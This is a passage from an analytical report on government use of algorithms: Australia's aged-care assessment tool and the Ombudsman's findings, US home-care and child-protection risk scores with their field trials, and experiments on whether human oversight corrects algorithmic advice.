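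When results look wrong, the department tends to point to the answers that assessors entered. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this "missed the point". Both could be right, since some bad results must come from bad answers and others from the formula. But because assessors cannot override the result, they have an incentive to exaggerate. An assessor who is sure that a client needs level 5 but sees the program produce level 4 can go back and describe the client's difficulties as a little more severe. I know of no evidence of how often this happens.

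### Requests for review

An applicant who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Aged Care Guide reports 989 such requests under the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them, and the reported outcomes cover 541:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
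| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

When the department either confirmed or changed a decision, it changed the decision 59% of the time. The rate for all assessments is presumably much lower, because people ask for a review when they have reason to think something went wrong. Even 989 requests would be less than 1% of the more than 200,000 assessments the department completed in 2024–25, but the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of errors. Many frail people will not start a dispute with a government department, and those who got too much funding have no reason to.

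It is also unclear how much a reviewer can do. If the Rules bind the assessor, they presumably bind the reviewer too, who could then correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not overturn a bad result that came from correct answers. So an appeal would help a woman whose assessor forgot to record her falls, but not one whose assessor recorded everything and still thinks the level is too low.

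### The Ombudsman's report and the government's response

Political pressure grew through 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. In April the Ombudsman announced an investigation, which the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In June, HelloCare (2026) described an opposition bill that would let assessors vary the result again, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle everyone assessed since November 2025 to a new assessment. In July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

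The government's first concession, also in July, was a procedure that lets assessors refer a result to the department when they think it is wrong. On 16 October it announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027. Both leave the decision with the department, so the assessor who met the person can only ask for a different result.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October. Its central finding was that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Anderson also found that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

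UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department gave the public the impression that its trials and consultation had covered the current tool, when they had covered earlier versions and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. This undermines its own defence, because the algorithm depends on answers from skilled assessors.

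Anderson said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The statements are compatible, because the official meant that the equations were simple enough to understand, while Anderson meant that nobody outside the department could see how they worked. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended publishing such algorithms, and Anderson found that the department had not complied. The department released information about the classification on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, and Anderson could not yet say whether experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

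Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law to let the officials who sign the decisions substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Anderson also recommended an independent clinical evaluation, better explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the override recommendation and pointed to its escalation procedure. The ministers said they would consider the report carefully. They have also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, which is due to be published in the first half of 2027.

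In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate people's needs. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027, and its Labor members reserved their position until the final report.

### Scored care in Arkansas and Idaho

American states had similar disputes a decade earlier over Medicaid-funded home care. In Arkansas, nurses used to visit disabled people and decide how many hours of help they should get each week. In 2016 the state began using an assessment from interRAI, an international research network, and an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not change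 the result.

Much like Australia, the state argued in its defence that the old system had depended too heavily on the individual nurse. But the lawsuits exposed mistakes that an outsider could hardly have found. For example, the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which reduced some people's hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the patients, also described an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. The answer was literally true, but a nurse who was free to set the hours would never have taken it to mean that he needed less care.

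The courts ruled mainly on procedure. In *Ledgerwood* (2017) the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from applying the new method to the people who had sued. In 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice. Neither ruling established that an algorithm may not decide how much care someone gets.

In the Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court examined the calculation more closely. Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The court ordered disclosure, which showed that the state had built the formula from old records after discarding about two-thirds of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 the judge held that the tool produced arbitrary results and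 violated the right to due process, and the state later agreed to develop a new one.

Disputes over interRAI assessments arose again in Indiana and Nebraska in 2026. Each government that uses such a questionnaire chooses whether the score sets the hours of care or only informs the person who sets them.

### What nobody has measured

The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the Australian algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The claim that the algorithm underestimates needs rests on complaints, successful reviews and the opinions of people who know the system well. This evidence is enough to justify an investigation, but not to determine whether 2% or 30% of the levels are wrong.

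The department's case has a similar gap. It removed the override to make decisions consistent, but it has not shown how much assessors would disagree with one another if they could choose the level themselves. The algorithm always gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors who visit the same man may enter different answers, especially if he is too proud to tell one of them that he needs help.

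A fairly cheap study could measure both kinds of disagreement. Two assessors would separately visit the same 500 people, fill in the questionnaire, and write down the level they would choose themselves before seeing the program's result. If their own choices differed for 200 people and the program's levels for only 50, the algorithm would be making decisions much less arbitrary, and the department would have a good argument for limiting overrides. If the program's levels differed for 180, most of the inconsistency would remain because the assessors had answered the questionnaire differently, and taking away their discretion would have achieved very little.

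Finding out which levels were right would take longer. Researchers would have to record falls, hospital stays and moves into nursing homes for a year or more, then compare people whose assessor agreed with the program's level to people at the same level whose assessor wanted a higher one. If the second group did much worse, the assessors were probably noticing something that the questionnaire misses.

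## Field studies of risk scores in child protection

Nobody has run a field study of the Australian home-care algorithm. The evidence is better in child protection because several American counties have let researchers compare decisions made with and without a risk score, three of them in randomised trials. Most of this research is about screening, the choice whether to investigate a report, and its findings may not apply to decisions to remove a child from home.

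### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, was a member. Both have since published studies of its effects.

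Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the county's screeners have discretion only over other reports, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how they screen a report. The screener reads the allegations, looks through the family's records and then runs the tool. The tool uses data about everyone named in the report, including parents, other members of the household and the alleged abuser. Its inputs come from earlier child-protection reports, courts, the jail, other county services and the child's birth record, and do not include race.

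The tool is a fairly simple statistical model. Its developers built it using nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 types of data, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The model gives each useful piece of data a weight, adds up the weights and converts the result into a score from 1 to 20. If several children live in the home, the screener sees only the highest score.

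For many of the highest and lowest scores, the screener sees a recommendation instead of a number. A score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the home, triggers a "high-risk protocol". The software selects an investigation by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject the report. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to reject the report. Supervisors often override these defaults, including about a quarter of the high-risk ones in an early study.

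Nobody uses the score after screening. The investigator who visits the family never sees it, and neither does any caseworker who later considers removal.

The score estimates the likelihood that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. On its website, the county calls this the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but court-ordered removal and harm are different outcomes. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that prediction because people report families for many reasons other than serious abuse.

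If agencies treat families unequally, a model trained to predict removal will probably learn some of that inequality, even if race is not one of its inputs. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. County records are also likely to contain more information about people who rely on public services. A mother who gets addiction treatment at a public clinic may appear in them, while one who pays a private clinic probably doesn't.

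### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

About half of the child protection reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that screeners were free to reject. Before the county introduced its risk-scoring tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with similar scores and allegations, it shrank from 6.4 points to about 3.3.

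Most of the improvement came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by about two thirds. The software usually sends these reports to investigation by default, so the result may depend more on the default than on the information in the score. A county that shows its workers the score without setting a default may not see the same effect.

The tool also seems to have narrowed the racial gap in removals by 1.7 percentage points. Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was about 3.5 points more likely to lead to removal within three months. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, the researchers used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, as a comparison. The removal estimate is less certain than the one for screening and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

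The share of reports that screeners rejected but that still ended in removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. These figures suggest that the gap did not narrow because the county started to overlook Black children in danger. The larger relative fall for white children suggests that it narrowed partly because the county began to investigate high-risk white families it had previously missed.

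But the study measures mistakes by later removals, so it assumes that those removals were right. The overall screening gap also widened again in later years, although the improvement for the highest scores lasted. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. In an earlier version of the study, which the county quoted in its 2024 review, the tool reduced the gap in removals by 73%. In the published version, the reduction is 48%.

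The county also commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University, who had not built the tool. The first followed trends before and after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that this method is weaker than a randomised trial. The evaluation suggested that screeners chose more accurately which families to investigate, particularly among white families, but there was too little data to be sure.

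Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* summarises the second evaluation, which compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. Screeners investigated fewer low-risk families and more high-risk ones. Removals after an investigation fell, and so did repeat reports, except in the highest-risk group. The county was also 20% less likely to open a case after investigating, but that likelihood fell by 18% for abuse reports, which the tool could not affect, so the tool probably had little to do with the change. The county's statement that the racial gap in removals disappeared entirely also calls for caution, because that result was not statistically significant and the second period included the first year of the pandemic.

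Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the screeners. They calculated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, compared with 9% in the screeners' actual decisions. The screeners said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for information the tool did not have.

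This result is compatible with what Rittenhouse and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. Screeners with the tool had a smaller gap than screeners without it, and a smaller gap than the tool would have had alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object, correctly, that the tool was never meant to work alone. The comparison is still useful to anyone considering whether to automate the decision, because it suggests that some of the improvement would be lost without the screeners.

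### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether scores make children safer comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children, and whether workers could see a score for them was decided at random. The tool came from Vaithianathan's research centre. Grimon and Mills did not build it, but their study belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

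In this county, about five social workers meet in the morning to screen reports together. They read each report aloud, look up the family's history and discuss the case until they agree. They investigate about 30% of reports. During the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022, one of them also opened the tool, which displayed a score for half of the families and nothing for the rest. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

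Grimon and Mills avoided the main weakness of the Allegheny studies by measuring harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the developers controlled. Their harm measure combined six kinds of hospital visit that may indicate maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that ordinary care would have prevented. Children with higher scores had more of these visits, so the scores reflect some danger even though the model predicts removal from the home.

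Children whose scores were available did better on the combined measure. They had 21% fewer injury-related admissions, or about three fewer per 100 children. The share of children with the worst hospital records fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The statistical evidence is moderate. If the tool had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the combined measure would arise by chance in nearly 5% of trials, and a difference as large as the one in injury-related admissions would arise in nearly 7%.

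Surprisingly, teams with the score did not investigate more families than other teams, or investigate high-scoring children more often. The improvement seems to have come from better choices about which children to investigate within each level of risk. After examining the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. If so, the tool helped because workers did not simply follow it. The researchers also estimated the results of investigating by score alone, and found that workers with the tool would probably have done better.

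The trial provides weaker evidence about race. Among children with low scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when workers were not shown the score, and the difference almost disappeared when they were. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. The Allegheny evaluation summary of 2023 lists a statistically significant 56% reduction in the racial gap in hospital visits from an earlier version of this trial. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in the software procedure they had used to test such gaps, and the reductions are no longer statistically significant.

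Risk scores have had smaller effects in other counties. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county where a technical limitation allowed the score to be shown in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Their study had about 130,000 observations, far more than the trial. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports and sent more families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The score made no difference to how teams handled high-risk reports, and its effects faded over time.

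### What workers do with a score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) filmed screening team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, during another randomised trial. None of them had helped develop the risk-scoring tool. They obtained usable transcripts covering 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to a score.

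The teams spent about 12 minutes on a typical report. When the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. They found mid-range scores useless. One worker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a flaw in it. They attributed one score of 19 to old problems that the agency had already investigated, and rejected the report.

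Only two high scores changed a decision. In one case, the team had rejected a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable rejecting a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, and the team alerted the colleagues handling it.

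Some of the workers' objections were correct. The model did not use the current allegation at all, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a score of 1. Better statistical methods could not fix this without different data.

The transcripts seem hard to reconcile with the fall in injuries in the other Colorado trial. The timing of the score may explain the difference. In Douglas County, teams had to discuss the report and reach an assessment before they opened the score, so they already had a judgment to defend. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. Nobody has tested this explanation, though a county could do so cheaply by varying the order. The Douglas County trial was also too small to detect an effect on children's safety.

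In its first year, Allegheny County's risk-scoring tool miscalculated some scores because of a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the wrong ones on their screens.

This is good evidence against automation bias among those screeners, but most of the errors were small and the workers had years of experience without the tool. Newer staff may be different. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. Child-protection agencies lose staff quickly, so the workers who noticed something wrong in 2016 will eventually leave.

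Training might help. Screeners in Allegheny County told another group of researchers that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some changed the data slightly and reran the tool to see what would happen. Others felt pressure to agree with the tool.

### Why most warnings of rare harm are false alarms

In the mid-2010s, Los Angeles County tested a model on past cases to see whether it could identify children who would die or suffer severe harm. The model flagged 4,000 children, but only 171 of them, about 4%, came to such harm.

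Even a quite accurate model can produce this result. Suppose the 4,000 came from 100,000 children and the model caught three quarters of the severe cases.

| | Severely harmed | Not severely harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 171 | 3,829 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 57 | 95,943 | 96,000 |
| Total | 228 | 99,772 | 100,000 |

This model correctly clears 96% of the children who are not severely harmed, but that group is so large that the remaining 4% far outnumber the 171. Halving the rate of false alarms would raise the share of correct warnings only to about 8%. For half of the warnings to be correct, the model would have to clear more than 99.8% of the children who are not severely harmed.

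Whether 4% is a bad result depends on what the agency does with the flagged children. If it visited 4,000 children at random, it would expect to find about nine of the severe cases. If it visited the 4,000 flagged children, it would find 171. But if it removed all 4,000 flagged children from their homes, it would separate about 22 other children from their parents for every child it saved from severe harm, and it would still miss 57 severe cases.

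Reviews of child deaths make prediction look easier than it is. FREOPP, a think tank that favours these models, notes that such reviews very often find earlier reports, police calls and hospital visits that might have formed a pattern if someone had looked at them together. That is a fair argument for assembling the information. But a review starts from a child who died. A screener sees all the families with a similar pattern, and in almost all of them no child will die.

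Models that predict removal have much better figures, largely because removal is far more common. In the Colorado trial, 48% of children with a score of 20 could expect to be removed within two years, compared with 35% in Douglas County. The Colorado figure does not mean that half of those children were in mortal danger.

### Tools that agencies dropped

Illinois used Eckerd's Rapid Safety Feedback, a program that estimated children's risk of death or serious injury. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in 2017 that it had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or higher, and 369 of them a probability of 100%. Those figures could not have been right, since far fewer children were dying or being seriously injured. Caseworkers could not keep up with the alerts. The program had also given little warning about several children who died, and the head of the state's child protection agency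 ended the contract.

A badly calibrated score is worse than an imprecise one because staff cannot use it to decide which alerts to handle first. If 369 children all have a risk score of 100%, the worker still has to choose which of them to visit that day.

Oregon stopped using its screening model in 2022 for a different reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the concern was the model's potential effect on Black families, and that California abandoned its plans for a similar tool partly for the same reason. Oregon's decision came shortly after the Associated Press reported on the racial gap that Cheng and colleagues had calculated for Allegheny County.

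In both decisions, much depended on what the model was compared with. People were alarmed by the gap the Allegheny tool would have produced if it had made decisions alone, but Oregon did not use its model that way. Oregon replaced its model with Structured Decision Making, a checklist that uses a formula to score workers' answers to set questions. About two thirds of American states use a version of it. In a California comparison, 75% of the children whom a statistical model ranked as riskiest later went into foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen by the checklist. Putnam-Hornstein led that study, and the test suits a model designed to predict how the system will act. Still, an agency that drops a model because of bias should check whether the replacement is less biased.

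### Models in use and under development

New York City applies its models after its child protection agency has accepted a report. One model estimates how likely a child in an open investigation is to suffer serious physical or sexual abuse, and the agency sends high-scoring cases to experienced staff who check the investigator's work. The Markup found in 2025 that this model used 279 variables. Another model helps staff choose which families in preventive services get an extra meeting before the agency closes their case. The first model predicts abuse rather than removal, and abuse is closer to what the public cares about. But serious abuse is also rarer than removal, so a larger share of the warnings will be false. For a family wrongly flagged, a second review of the file is a mild consequence, though it may lead to further visits.

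There is less evidence on tools used during investigations. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting these tools reduced confirmed maltreatment by around 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. It is unclear whether fewer children were maltreated or investigators confirmed fewer allegations.

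The federal government now promotes these models. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* describes a meeting that the Administration for Children and Families, the responsible federal agency, held with 21 state and local agencies. Only four of the states represented had counties that used the models. Idaho was preparing a statewide system with risk scores for new reports and for supervising open cases. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that the agency published a paper in favour of predictive models in 2026 and offered $6 million in grants for pilot projects. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* reports that the pilots must include an evaluation and that the government hopes to repeat them nationally.

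Six million dollars is little for a country whose agencies receive about four million calls a year, but it could pay for several good trials. The most useful would compare the same model with and without a default, or test it in counties with many Black families, where the Colorado results are weakest.

None of the models in the studies described here could read text. The Colorado model did not use the current allegation, partly because the text of new reports never reached the state's servers. Language models could read that text, along with years of case notes, which would address the workers' most common objection. They could also show workers which sentence raised concern, which a score of 16 does not.

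Case notes contain much that current models miss. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) used an older kind of text analysis and found risks that are hard to put into numbers. The child-welfare system itself creates some of them, for example when caseworkers watch parents too closely and give them little say. But the notes give only the caseworker's side, so if a worker describes a frightened mother as hostile, a model that uses the notes will classify her as hostile too. Many English councils already use language models to turn recordings of social workers' visits into notes, so one model may soon assess a family from another model's summary.

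### Why the results do not carry over to removal

The evidence supports using scores in screening, with some conditions. Agencies cannot visit every family, so they have to rank reports somehow, and a score can improve the ranking even if it is often wrong. In the Colorado trial, using a score seems to have prevented injuries without increasing the number of investigations. But workers could ignore the score, and they had information that the model lacked. An agency that automated screening would be doing something none of these trials tested.

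An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and damage its reputation, but it usually ends within two months. Someone also visits the home and can discover that the score was wrong, whereas a mistaken removal is much harder to discover.

Removing children based on the score would also be circular, because the model estimates how likely officials and judges are to remove a child, not whether they should. If a Colorado county removed every child with a score of 20, all of them would be in care and the model would appear perfectly accurate, even though 52 of every 100 would otherwise have stayed at home for at least two years.

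Merely seeing a risk score may influence officials' decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened. Baron told StateScoop that the tool is only a prompt for staff to pay attention to a family, never an instruction to remove a child.

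This is the most direct evidence that a score can affect removals, and the score may well have protected some children. But the evidence doesn't show that the additional removals were right. Children in foster care have less contact with the parents someone might report, so later reports could fall even if some of the children had been safe at home. The extra removals will also enter the records developers use to build the next model, which would then be trained to score similar children as needing foster care.

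The other trials can't settle the matter. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, only about 2% of children were removed from home, and the trial had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting even a 15% change. A better approach might build on Doyle's Illinois study, which compared children whose investigators differed in their readiness to use foster care. Researchers could calculate risk scores for such children afterwards and check whether those with high scores did better in care or at home. Unlike a forecast of removal, this would at least measure the benefit of removal.

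Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about ¥1 billion on an AI system to advise whether to take a child into temporary protective custody. It was trained on about 5,000 cases and used 91 items of information to give a score from 0 to 100. When officials tested it on 100 past cases, experienced staff considered 62 of the scores doubtful, many because they were far too low. One child had described a severe beating by her mother but had no visible injuries, and the system scored her need for custody at 2 or 3. The staff could be wrong about some of the 62, but a program that gives so little weight to a child's account is missing the evidence on which many of these decisions depend. The agency postponed the system in 2025.

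Mie Prefecture was already using a separate system. In 2022 it estimated the likelihood of custody for a young girl with bruises at 39%. Officials decided to leave her at home, partly because her mother seemed willing to cooperate, and the girl died the following year. The 39% may have been a correct estimate of how often officials had taken similar children into custody.

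## Experiments on whether human review corrects the machine

The officials in Mie could reject the 39% estimate, and the Colorado screeners could ignore a score. That discretion prevents errors only if people tend to use it in the right cases, and researchers can measure how often they do.

### How many overrides have to be right

When officials override a program's yes-or-no decisions, accuracy improves only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a program makes 10,000 such decisions and gets 9,000 right. Officials override 500, and 60% of those overrides are right. They correct 300 errors and create 200 new ones, so the total falls from 1,000 errors to 900. If only 40% of the overrides were right, the total would rise to 1,100.

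This is hard because the program is wrong in only one case out of ten. Officials who overrode it in 500 cases picked at random would correct about 50 errors and create about 450. To correct more errors than they create, they have to pick cases in which the program is wrong more than half the time, which is over five times its usual error rate. If the program were right 99% of the time, they would need cases with over fifty times its usual error rate. To find such cases, officials need a specific reason to doubt a particular result, such as a letter that never reached the file, rather than a general distrust of the program.

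When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. If Australia's home-care assessors could change the funding level, for example, an assessor might move someone from level 3 to level 5 when the correct level was 4.

The break-even point changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment does three times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, and let *q* be the share of overrides that are right. An override that restores a payment prevents three units of harm if it is right and causes one if it is wrong:

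- overrides that restore a payment do more good than harm if 3*q* > 1 − *q*, so more than 25% must be right
- overrides that stop a payment do more good than harm if *q* > 3(1 − *q*), so more than 75% must be right

If wrongly stopping a payment does three times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, officials can reduce the total harm even when most of their overrides are mistaken. Officials who restore 500 payments and are right about only 200 correct 200 errors and introduce 300, but they still reduce the harm because 200 × 3 is more than 300 × 1. This supports letting officials approve claims more freely than they refuse them, but someone has to choose the weight of three. In child protection, people who disagree about how a wrongful removal compares with leaving a child in danger could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same overrides helped.

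Researchers also need to know which answers were right, and they often can't tell from real case files. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which they know the right answers in advance.

### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants considered a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second in any of the experiments, so they provided no evidence that people trust machines too much.

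In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more willing to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

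These results suggest that Dutch officials do not trust an algorithm more than an expert. That is only limited reassurance about *automation bias*, because officials who would follow a mistaken expert may follow a mistaken program just as readily.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on discrimination with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a sums test or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well an applicant they chose had done. About a third of the professionals chose alone,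 another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that ignored both.

Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. They followed the two models equally often, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

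Automation bias does not explain this, because the professionals took little notice of either model. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. They ignored much of the useful advice, yet the model's bias still affected their choices. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

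*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. The participants were 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions beforehand, so they could control how many were wrong.

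| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor chatbots helped caseworkers on average. But caseworkers with the best chatbots averaged about 34 right answers, when copying every suggestion would have given them at least 43. Almost every time they overrode one of these chatbots, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions also misled caseworkers about things they would normally have known, reducing their accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds.

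The caseworkers therefore accepted too many of the chatbot's wrong answers and rejected too many of its correct ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would have made them reject more of both. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they might do better at work, where they can open the manual. But an actual chatbot built for such caseworkers got 85% of the questions right, which is above the level of about 80% at which caseworkers' scores began to fall behind the chatbot's accuracy. As chatbots improve, rejecting good advice will probably become the more common mistake.

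*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found the same imbalance among people with no connection to welfare. Members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy both rejected correct advice from an AI system more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not test whether people notice an error when the system gives no warning. Errors of that kind left many British women with underpaid pensions.

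### A prediction that changed whom caseworkers helped

A program can also affect officials' work without anyone following or overriding it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a field experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data from 2013 and 2014. A statistical model predicted how long each jobseeker would be unemployed. Caseworkers gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early.

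The caseworkers learned from the predictions, but they gave more attention to the jobseekers who were predicted to find work quickly. They were more likely to schedule a second meeting with these jobseekers within a month. The jobseekers then left unemployment sooner, and their later wages were no lower.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If the model predicts two months and the jobseeker is still unemployed after five, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong, whereas a long search looks normal if the model predicted a year. Without a prediction, caseworkers put no extra effort into people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that they prefer easy cases. The blame explanation fits the data well, but the experiment did not test it directly because it did not vary how closely supervisors watched the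 caseworkers.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that the evidence does not support the assumption behind laws such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act that people can oversee algorithms reasonably well. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can get around this by having someone approve every result. Others require that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be "meaningful". But American judges with full discretion have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how a program works, which these policies commonly require, can even make people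 trust its wrong results more.

Green also argues that oversight rules make bad tools acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and can blame that person if something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

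Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after a public review. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm should do most of the work, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. Under this proposal, computers would do most pension calculations.

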